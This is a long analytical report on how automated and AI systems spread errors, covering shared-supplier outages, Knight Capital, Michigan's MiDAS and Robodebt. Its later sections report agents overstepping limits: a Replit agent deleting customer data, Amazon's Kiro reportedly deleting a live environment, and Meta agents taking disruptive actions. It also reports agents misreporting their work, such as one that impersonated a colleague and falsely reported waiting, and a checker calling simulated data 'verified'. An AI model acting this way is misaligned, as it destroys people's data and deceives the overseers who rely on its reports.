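Nobody has yet validated this theoretical framework in the field. Srivastava and Sah say a proper test would need more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation. Researchers would also have to know how many systems ran without incident, which public databases of AI failures do not record.

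### Clerks also make mistakes together

The comparison so far has favored the clerks by assuming that their errors were independent. Clerks' errors can also have a shared cause, such as a confusing form or a bad training course. Even a correlation of 0.0001 among their errors would double the variance and raise the standard deviation from 10 to 14.

If 500 claims a day depend on the ambiguous clause on burst pipes and half the clerks misread it, they get about 250 claims wrong every day. A programmer has to choose one reading for all 500, so the software gets either none or all of them wrong. If the programmer is as likely as a clerk to misread the clause, the expected number of errors is still 250 a day. But clerks would also get all 500 wrong if the insurer had taught every one of them the wrong reading.

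The UK's state pension shows how large a shared human error can become. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) reported that the government had underpaid an estimated 134,000 pensioners and expected to owe them about £1.05 billion. The earliest underpayment known at the time dated from 1985. Caseworkers had to check at least three computer systems and apply rules that only a few specialists fully understood. They also had to set manual reminders to review pensions later, such as when someone turned 80, and sometimes forgot. Managers gave new claims priority over the reminders. When staff acted on a reminder, they made mistakes because the instructions were hard to use and their training did not cover complex cases.

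Errors with shared causes can therefore cost £1 billion without much automation, but they seem to spread differently when people make them. The caseworkers made mistakes some of the time, and the living pensioners affected were about 0.9% of those on the older type of pension. The losses built up over decades, at about £30 million a year if spread evenly, and the amount in any one year was too small for the department's sample checks to pick up. Individual pensioners and a journalist exposed the problem in 2020. A software fault that wrongly paid every pensioner in the same group would have cost far more per month, but complaints might have revealed it much sooner.

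Software faults may also be easier to repair. If the insurer's limit for water damage is wrong, one correction fixes future claims, and the insurer can rerun the old ones as long as it has kept the records. By contrast, the pensions department expected to review about 400,000 cases by hand, using 544 staff until the end of 2023. The National Audit Office found that the same complex rules and manual steps had led to new errors in the corrections, and recommended that the department consider automating more of the work.

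## What happens when many organisations rely on the same system?

The Equifax fault reached many lenders at once because they all bought scores from the same company. This can happen to any organisations that rent software, computing power or AI models from the same supplier.

Suppose ten insurers each build their own claims system, and each system makes only wrong decisions on one day in 200. On any given day, there is about a 5% chance that at least one system fails and almost no chance that all ten do. If the insurers all rent a single system, there is a 0.5% chance each day that all ten insurers have a failure at once. Each insurer's average loss is the same either way, but when the shared system fails, all ten need help from the same engineers on the same day.

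Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field grows the same crop.

### How a better tool can make everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared tool can do harm even if nothing breaks. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or a tool available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available. The tool is more accurate than either firm's recruiters, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

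In an invented example, three candidates are worth £100,000, £50,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In this example, each wrong pair makes a ranking half as likely if recruiters produce it, and 0.46 times as likely if the tool does. The recruiters then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the tool 60%.

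| Who uses the tool | Average value of a firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Neither firm | £62,100 each |
| One firm | £63,800 for that firm, £61,400 for the other |
| Both firms | £61,800 each |

Both firms use the tool because each gains from using it whatever the other does, but each ends up £300 worse off than if neither had used it.

When two firms use the same hiring tool, the loss comes from the second hire. The second firm takes the next name on the same list, whereas its own recruiters would assess the remaining candidates independently. The tool ranks the best candidate last 12.7% of the time, and then neither firm hires that person. Two separate teams of recruiters both miss the best candidate only 11.6% of the time, although each team is less accurate than the tool.

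The effect is small in this case, at about 0.5%, and in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, where firms lose about 4% in one and about 0.2% in another. They proved that under the Mallows model, however good the recruiters are, there is always some better tool that leaves two firms worse off. But if the tool is much better than the recruiters, both firms gain. Under another standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference, and in some conditions a firm does better by using the same tool as its rival.

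Later theory has mostly found the danger modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss stays modest if firms can choose whether to adopt the common tool. It also compares firms that share one algorithm, firms that use different algorithms, and firms that share an ensemble, which combines the rankings of several algorithms into one. The shared ensemble did best, closely followed by different algorithms, because both draw on more independent estimates of each candidate than a single algorithm does.

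The paradox depends on hiring firms competing for the same people. Insurers settle their own customers' claims and do not compete for them, so a shared claims system would not hurt them in this way. It might if they used it to decide whom to insure.

### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do, using two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Whenever two models both got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether the models had picked the same wrong answer.

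| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they were slightly more likely to give the same wrong answer if the same company had built them. After adjusting for accuracy, the difference was about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, where sharing a basic design added another 8. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining mistakes coincided, even when different companies had built them. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

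Comparing the models with random guessing probably makes them look more alike than they are. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who had never met would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. If the answer key contains an error, two models that are both right will appear to share a mistake. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and today's are far more accurate. If the trend Kim and colleagues found has continued, newer models' errors are more alike, but this would need to be measured.

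These figures measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they cannot predict how many of its old errors an insurer would keep after changing supplier. They do suggest that a second supplier gives less protection against bad judgement than the different brand names imply. If the insurer ran two models side by side and investigated only the claims on which they disagreed, a 60% match rate would mean missing most of the claims that both got wrong. A second supplier is more useful as a backup when the first one's servers stop working.

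If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can try another, unless every employer uses a model that rejects the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) raised this concern in *Picking on the Same Person*, and Kim and colleagues simulated it with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, the figure would be 75%, because they would all interview the same quarter.

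Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, firms did best when they used the latest model from each company, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed their similarity. Successful applicants also did better when all firms used one model, since they received more offers to choose from. The harm falls on the people whom the shared model rates poorly, and an average across all applicants can hide it.

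### Three outages

Failures of shared infrastructure are easier to observe than shared judgement. In July 2024 an update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, crashed Windows computers around the world, while Mac and Linux machines kept working. CrowdStrike blamed a "single content update for Windows hosts", as Computer Weekly reported in *Global Microsoft outage hits NHS GP IT system*. In England the crash took down EMIS, the record system that about 3,700 GP practices use, according to The Independent's *Third of England's pharmacy drug supplies hit by global IT outage*. A third of deliveries to pharmacies were affected, and Royal Surrey hospital could not give its scheduled radiotherapy.

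Some of the fallbacks were vulnerable to the same outage. Officials told pharmacies to send patients who urgently needed prescriptions to NHS 111, the health service's telephone line, but the outage had disrupted that too. CrowdStrike released a fix the same day. By Saturday most pharmacy systems were working again, but the National Pharmacy Association expected backlogs through the weekend.

The October 2025 failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, began in the automated software that maintains its DNS records, which let computers find each other by name. The software had a race condition, a fault that appears only when automated steps happen in an unlucky order. As a result, the software erased the entry for a widely used database service in one region, and the disruption spread through AWS, as Hall (2026) recounts in *AI code quality*.

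Microsoft's outage of November 12–13, 2026 followed a faulty fix that the company had begun installing in July on the servers that form a gateway in front of many Microsoft 365 services, including email. The fault had no visible effect for more than three months. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they used weaker machines, and the fault was worse on newer ones. About 15 hours before the outage, a routine switch moved traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meetings service, onto the same gateway. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. Then US traffic reached its daily peak, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Massive Outage* (2026), which quotes the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna.

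As servers froze, the traffic system sent their users to servers that were still working. This normally keeps a service running, but those servers had the same fault. Each remaining server has to carry 16% more traffic than usual when 14% of servers are missing, and five times as much when 80% are missing. Within two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding. A separate problem disabled the safeguards that should have confined the failure to one part of the gateway.

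Microsoft had plenty of spare servers, but they formed only one of Reason's layers of defence because they all ran the same code. Windows Central reports in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) that Microsoft now plans to make its failure zones smaller so that a fault reaches fewer servers.

User complaints on the website Downdetector rose sharply within about an hour. They came from 74 countries, and those about Outlook peaked at 138,058, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026). Finding and repairing the cause took much longer. Microsoft needed about three hours to establish that the problem was missing servers, not extra traffic. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) lists five steps for repairing each server, including two restarts.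 Waiting traffic overwhelmed some servers as soon as they returned, and the company's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* dates the active impact from 16:20 UTC on November 12 to 16:10 the next day.

### The same outage in a court, a council and a warehouse

Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes how the Microsoft failure had quite different effects on organisations that depended on the same servers.

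| Organisation | What stopped | What still worked | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's courts | Emailed login codes that lawyers need to file documents | The Supreme Court's other systems, including online judgments | Suspended legal deadlines for two days |
| Hamilton City Council, New Zealand | Online payments and some applications | Payment at the counter | Kept online services closed over the weekend, then reopened them one by one after checks |
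| NHS Supply Chain, England | Prompt handling of incoming orders and of referral forms for home deliveries | Warehouses, transport and a supplier portal | Telephoned customers |

The Brazilian Supreme Court's filing system was still working during the Microsoft outage, but lawyers may have been unable to log in because the login code came by email, according to Correio Braziliense's *STF suspende prazos processuais após pane em serviços da Microsoft* (2026). Filing a case therefore depended on Microsoft's email service.

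The courts could repair most of the damage by decree, partly because everyone had the same problem. The National Council of Justice suspended deadlines across the country for two days, and judges could consider cases outside those days if someone proved that the outage had affected them, according to TNOnline's *CNJ suspende prazos processuais em todo o país após falha da Microsoft*. A lawyer whose own email had failed would probably have had to argue for an extension alone. People can be more forgiving when a failure is shared, and an organisation that chooses an unusual supplier gives up that benefit.

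Patients still need supplies during an outage, so a logistics company has to find out which orders went through. Eurasia Review gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent that orders medical supplies for a hospital just before its connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives. If the agent reorders when the service returns, the hospital gets two shipments. This risk makes Hamilton's slow reopening look sensible, since Microsoft could report that its servers were healthy but could not know which of the council's transactions had finished.

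Accounts of the harm in Britain differ. In *Worldwide Microsoft outage did not put NHS patients at risk, minister claims*, Quinn reports that the minister Ian Murray knew of no delays in the NHS. The opposition's Rebecca Paul said that at least 47 NHS trusts had reported difficulties and that some services had gone back to pen and paper. Both statements could be true if staff avoided delays by working by hand, or if nobody had yet counted the delays.

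### Did AI-written code cause any of them?

Nobody has shown that AI-written code caused any of the three outages. El Cronista reports that Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause of the November outage. Hall notes that the published cause of the AWS failure was a defect in automation, not AI-written code. These are the companies' own explanations, and both sell AI products. But the explanations are specific, and people made mistakes such as testing on the wrong hardware long before AI coding tools existed.

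Allen (2026), an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, suspects in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* that AI contributed indirectly to the outages. He blames executives who make bad decisions because of AI hype and engineers who are losing their skills, and he admits to approving code that he should have reviewed more carefully. This is a plausible account of how software could become less reliable, but it does not connect any of the outages to a particular piece of AI-written code.

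Hall describes smaller incidents with a clearer link to AI. An AI agent at the software company Replit deleted data from a customer's database because the company had not properly separated test data from live data. Amazon says that in one incident in its retail business, an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. Press reports linked an AI coding tool to an interruption of AWS Cost Explorer, a service that tracks customers' spending. Amazon disputes this and blames badly configured access controls.

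### When a supplier's model gets worse but stays online

An outage is immediately obvious, but a model that gives slightly worse answers may go unnoticed for weeks. The three changes that weakened Anthropic's coding agent in spring 2026 lasted 34, 15 and four days, and users noticed the problems before the company's own tests detected them. The infrastructure bugs of 2025 affected some answers for roughly a month, and users again reported problems before the cause was diagnosed.

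In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days, after users complained that the model had become excessively flattering. People notice flattery when they chat with a model, but they would be less likely to notice a model that had started rejecting slightly too many claims, especially if each refusal letter was well written.

The invented insurer decides about 100,000 claims in two working weeks, so a 15-day fault at its supplier could affect roughly that many. The insurer would not have changed anything itself, so its reviewers would have little reason to connect a few odd decisions with a change at the supplier. Each of the supplier's customers might see too few errors to be sure of a problem. The supplier has a better chance of noticing if customers complain, because it can pool their complaints.

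### How concentrated the suppliers are

After the Microsoft outage, Murray told the UK Parliament that there were "only a few suppliers in the marketplace" and that more than 90% of the civil service used a Microsoft product. Computer Weekly put EMIS's share of GP practices at 58%. Neither figure measures how much work would stop if the supplier failed. A civil servant who uses Microsoft only to write letters can manage without it for a day, but a GP who can't open a patient's record may have to turn the patient away.

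Market shares also don't measure indirect dependence. During one AWS outage, System C, a British health software company with 400 customers, lost its customer portal because the portal relied on Atlassian, which the outage had affected. Digital Health News' *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites* quotes System C's email to customers about this. In November 2026 the Microsoft failure broke the tools that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants read users' Microsoft mail and calendars. An insurer that kept both assistants so that one could replace the other would have lost access to its email through both at once.

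## What happens when errors spread faster than people can respond?

A fault keeps doing harm until someone notices it, decides what to do and stops it. Afterwards the organisation has to repair the damage. A rough formula covers all these stages:

Harm = rate of wrong actions × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop) + clean-up

Suppose the insurer's AI system starts getting every claim wrong at nine in the morning, and a reviewer notices at ten. Managers take half an hour to agree to switch the system off, and the technical team takes another half-hour to do it. At 1,250 claims an hour, the system has made 2,500 wrong decisions by eleven. Redoing them at 12 minutes each would take 500 hours of work.

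The original 250 clerks could have done that work in two hours, but the ten reviewers need more than six working days and review nothing new during that time. As a result, about 100 unrelated errors that they would normally have seen also get through.

The insurer's ten reviewers need 25 minutes to redo the work from each minute of total failure, while 250 clerks would have needed one minute. The difference comes from having one twenty-fifth of the staff, so a more accurate system would not change it. Partial faults are more manageable. A fault that spoils 4% of claims produces 50 wrong decisions an hour, which is the most the ten reviewers can redo in that time, provided they can tell which claims it affected.

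The middle stage, deciding whether to stop the system, can be slow because stopping creates a backlog. Each day 10,000 new claims arrive, and the reviewers can handle only 400 by hand. Managers therefore have a good reason to wait until they are sure something is wrong, and the fault continues while they wait.

A fault can also do a lot of damage slowly. One that gets 2% of claims wrong takes about 12 working days to produce 2,500 wrong decisions, but it may go unnoticed for six months, and by then the total is about 25,000.

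### Tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called a process tightly coupled if each step quickly sets off the next in a fixed order, with little slack for pausing or doing things another way. Such a process leaves people little time to respond. In a loosely coupled process, people can put work aside, change the order or improvise. Perrow argued that if a tightly coupled system is also complex, so that its parts affect each other in ways its operators do not expect, serious accidents will happen from time to time however careful everyone is. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works.

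Manual claims handling was loosely coupled, mostly by accident, because a claim could wait for days between approval and payment. An AI system that approves a claim and pays it within seconds removes that delay. The insurer could restore some of the delay by releasing all payments at the end of the day. If someone then found a fault at eleven in the morning, the system would have made 2,500 wrong decisions but no wrong payments.

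Perrow's idea of coupling is hard to use for prediction, because coupling has no unit of measurement and is easier to recognise after an accident. But it helps explain why some faults do so much more damage than others of the same kind.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The most detailed account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

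Knight's software split each customer order into smaller orders and sent those to the exchanges. Knight stopped using one function, Power Peg, in 2003 but never deleted its code. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight Capital installed new code that reused the setting for Power Peg, an old trading function. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which did not track how many shares had been filled and so kept sending orders that the exchanges had already filled.

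The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. Its trades also moved prices for everyone else. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

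Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw almost at once that a huge position was building up in one account. Staff spent most of the 45 minutes working out the cause and stopping the problem. The cause was hard to trace because the account collected trades from several sources. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped trading when it passed that limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

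Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Undoing the latest change is usually sensible when something breaks just after an update, but here the danger was in the old code that the update was meant to replace.

Knight had no procedure for when its engineers should disconnect from the market, so they looked for the cause while the system kept trading and losing an average of about $10 million a minute. If they had disconnected first, they could have taken as long as they needed to investigate.

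Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. According to the SEC's order, Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send wrong orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### Michigan and Robodebt: years of wrong accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency made mistakes far more slowly than Knight and took much longer to stop. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used a computer program called MiDAS to identify fraud by people who had claimed unemployment benefits and to set their penalties, in many cases without any staff involvement.

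One common mistake came from averaging wages. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to about $460 a week, so the person appears to have been working while claiming to be unemployed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed using averaged wages to establish that someone had worked.

Several later checks measured how many accusations were wrong. A state auditor looked at appeals (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017), and the state reviewed some of the computer's findings in 2016 (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then re-examined cases in which staff had played some part, and gave interim results in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance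 fraud determinations* (2017). The final review covered only accusations that nobody had appealed (MIRS News Service, 2017).

| Cases | Share of accusations rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 92% | Open Minds |
| Computer findings in the 2016 review | 93% | Michigan Public |
| 14,454 cases with some staff involvement | 47.5% | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
| 40,195 cases that the computer decided | 85% | MIRS News Service |

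The final review suggests that the 92% figure from appeals was not far off overall, even though people who appeal are more likely to be innocent than people who do not. In that review, the agency reversed 85% of the computer's findings among people who had never appealed. Counting the results of appeals early on would have given good evidence that the whole system was wrong.

A reversal does not prove that the person was innocent, because the agency reversed wage-averaging cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and employers were often reluctant to supply them. The lower reversal rate for cases with staff involvement may mean that staff caught some errors, or that those cases were different. Wage averaging was behind 72% of the reversals in that group, so staff apparently let through mistakes that came from the agency's own rule.

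Appeals were a poor way to detect errors because many people did not know that the agency had accused them. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice, which kept people from appealing in time. Some took more than a year to find out what was going on, according to WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud*.

The agency also had no financial loss that would have revealed the errors. An insurer that overpays its customers eventually sees the cost in its accounts, but wrongful fines increased the agency's income. Its fund of penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, though not all of that growth came from wrong accusations. The state legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget.

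An 85% reversal rate implies about 34,000 wrong findings among the computer's cases, or roughly 1,500 a month. If the errors came at a steady rate, stopping automatic decisions after six months would have prevented almost three-quarters of them. The agency ended them in August 2015 and now has trained staff decide every fraud case.

The clean-up took longer than the fault had lasted. The agency finished its review in August 2017 and said it was refunding $20.8 million. It was still in court in July 2022, when the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could in most circumstances sue the state for money if a state officer had violated their constitutional rights. *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*, from the ACLU of Michigan, which supported the claimants, describes the ruling.

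Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used a similar shortcut. The government took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared it with what the person had reported every two weeks. It could treat any difference as a debt unless the recipient disproved it. People with irregular work were especially likely to receive a false bill because their income varied from the average. Tribunal members rejected some of these debts, but each decision applied to only one person, and the method stayed in use. In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt.

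### How an AI agent's mistake spreads

Both systems above applied a fixed rule repeatedly. An AI agent can also spread a mistake within a single task, because it stores its conclusions and relies on them later. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues traced how this happened in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, looking for the earliest error that led to each failure.

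In a simulated company, one agent in their paper had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the next 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. None of these steps would have been hard to correct, but the agent never checked whether it had asked the right person.

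In the 88 runs where Wang and colleagues could measure the timing, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. A typical error started as a wrong belief in an agent's plan or notes, which the agent passed to another agent that acted on it. In 74 of the 95 runs, agents kept and reused the wrong information.

Information that contradicted the error was usually available. It appeared before the failure in 68 runs, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs no agent mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one checker noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

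Agents or their tools responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but never fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept its mistaken belief, so the same problem came back. Restoring the agent to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the plan or the instructions were wrong, so the agent would probably have repeated the mistake. Knight's engineers had the same difficulty when they went back to an older version that contained the fault.

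A small model in the paper shows why correction matters over long tasks. At each step, an agent that is on track has a 3% chance of making an error. After an error, each step has a 5% chance of an irreversible failure. If errors are never corrected, the agent has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without such a failure. If each step also has a 25% chance of correcting the error, that figure rises to about 60%. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and real error rates vary with the task.

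How agents are connected also matters. Wang and colleagues describe another 2026 study in which researchers put faults into the messages between agents across 29,000 runs. Groups working in a chain or under a manager completed about 3% of their tasks, while groups in a flat arrangement completed 53%, because the correct information could still arrive by another route. This is close to Perrow's point about slack. In the same study, 21% of failures gave no immediate signal.

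Trying to recover can do harm, as in the example of the hospital that gets two shipments after an outage. In a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

The 95 runs show how errors spread but not how often agents fail to catch them, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. An agent that noticed its mistake and finished the task would not be in the sample. The AI model Claude traced the errors, and nobody has yet systematically checked its tracing against human judgement. In 59% of the runs that could be compared, the first error Claude identified was within one step of the mistake that earlier human reviewers had marked as decisive. The tasks were also mostly harmless, and in 92 of the 95 runs the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system.

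### Amazon: were the AI tools to blame?

Amazon gives its agents access to live systems, and its staff and management disagree about the consequences. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system without human intervention. According to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, four people familiar with the matter said the agent chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment. The interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which tracks spending, lasted 13 hours in parts of mainland China.

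Amazon replied in February 2026 that badly configured access controls were to blame and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the problem had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Employees also described an earlier outage involving another of the company's AI tools, but Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS.

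The two explanations are compatible. If the staff are right, the agent decided to delete a live environment, and its permissions allowed it to. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same, but would probably have hesitated first. Amazon called the AI tools' involvement a coincidence, yet it responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems and by training staff who use AI tools.

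More serious outages hit Amazon's shopping website in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported four incidents of the highest severity in a week, including one that lasted six hours and left customers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the incidents. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before managers met to discuss the outages.

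Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve any change they made with AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites the Financial Times. NDTV also reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews before deploying a change.

Amazon disputed much of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code and that reports of a new approval rule were false. In the one incident, an engineer relied on outdated advice from an AI tool. Amazon called this a user error that its systems had allowed to have a "broader impact than it should have". Even by Amazon's own account, one person's mistake spread too far because its systems did not contain it. Amazon did not explain in its statement who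 removed the reference to AI from the internal document, or why.

The outages came as Amazon was cutting corporate jobs, about 14,000 in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* quotes a long-serving employee who said that the workload was increasing and problems were piling up. A sign-off rule would have given senior engineers more to review just as the company was shrinking. But Roytburg reports that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, and no published figures show how many of the people who left used to prevent or repair outages. The cuts may have slowed the response to the outages, but there is no proof of this.

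Amazon continued to cut jobs in October 2026, including 1,000 mainly in the unit that runs the shopping website, according to Business Today's *Amazon slashes 250 jobs after issuing new AI rulebook for software engineers* (2026). The company had earlier aimed for 80% of its developers to use AI coding tools weekly. In new guidance, it told engineers that AI adoption rates and the number of code changes do not necessarily indicate productivity and may add cost and complexity.

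### Meta: more code, more incidents

Meta's internal figures measure the gap between making changes and dealing with their consequences. In January 2026, its leaders planned to give much of the daily work to AI agents and cut some teams by up to 60%. Reuters obtained internal documents about the plan, and The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* summarises the figures.

| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
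|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| New or upgraded features that reached users | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time staff spent responding to those incidents | +70% |

If the figures cover the same period, Meta had fewer than half as many major incidents per code change as before. Users want features rather than code changes, though, and the incident rate per feature that reached them was almost unchanged. Staff also had 40% more major incidents to handle, and each one took about 21% more of their time. A company can therefore make each change safer and still overload the people who repair the failures.

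Some of the evidence points directly to AI agents. An internal post in April said that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". The post presumably describes specific events, which makes it better evidence than a rise in two numbers over the same year, but it does not show how many of the additional incidents came from agents.

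Meta was also losing the people who handled incidents. It cut about 8,000 jobs on May 20 and moved 7,000 people into AI roles in the same week. Gergely estimates in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that infrastructure and product teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to reassignment, in addition to the layoffs. Some of these engineers knew things that nobody else on their team knew. Gergely also argues that a healthy on-call rota, in which engineers take turns responding to alerts, needs at least six people, while Meta's new teams had three to five. In a team of three, each engineer would be on call every third week, with less time for other work and less chance of finding a colleague who knew the system.

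These staff losses could explain some of the increase in response time, but not the first signs of trouble, because infrastructure teams had warned about reliability in March, two months before the cuts.

In June, hackers took over well-known Instagram accounts, including the dormant Obama White House account, through Meta's AI customer support bot. According to Gergely, a person only had to ask the bot to change the account's email address. This single fault exposed many accounts at once, but it came from giving a bot too much authority, so it is not evidence that AI-written code is unreliable.

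Meta confirmed that the reorganisation plan existed and had two stages, and that the 60% figure applied to scenarios for certain teams. It declined to comment on the internal data, so the four percentages rest on posts that Reuters saw. TechSpot's coverage of the Reuters report gives no starting numbers either, so a 40% increase could mean 14 incidents instead of 10 or 1,400 instead of 1,000. It is also unclear whether Meta changed what it counts as a major incident. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of more code and fewer engineers, Meta would have to compare incident rates for changes made by agents and by people on similar systems, and it has not published such a comparison.

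## How much checking does it take to notice a failing system?

Each day, the insurer's ten reviewers read 1,600 of its 10,000 claims. If they recognise 40% of the wrong decisions they read, which is plausible for hurried people checking a machine's work, how soon they notice a fault depends mostly on how often it causes errors.

### Common errors show up quickly and rare ones slowly

At the usual error rate of 1%, the reviewers see about 16 errors a day and catch about 6. If the rate rises to 3%, they catch about 19. The number caught at the usual rate varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so managers could set an alarm at 15 caught errors a day. It would give a false alarm about once in 390 working days and would have an 86% chance of going off on the first day of the rise.

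A small rise is much harder to notice. If the error rate goes from 1% to 1.2%, the reviewers catch about 7.7 errors a day instead of 6.4. It takes about 35 working days for their total to reach three standard deviations above normal, and by then the system has made 700 extra wrong decisions.

Now suppose a serious fault sends money to the wrong bank account in 1 claim in 2,000, or five a day. A claim that a reviewer opens has a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing this fault and of the reviewer recognising it. The chance of catching at least one in a day is

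1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^1,600 = 27%

Reviewers take almost four days on average to catch the first case, and there is about a 6% chance that they take more than nine days. Even then, a reviewer could correct the claim and treat it as a one-off, and reviewers need more than six days on average to find a second case.

The chance of noticing a fault depends on how many claims people read and hardly at all on what share of the total they read. If the insurer grew to 100,000 claims a day and kept the same ten reviewers, they would still have a 27% chance a day of catching the fault, but the fault would misdirect 50 payments a day instead of five.

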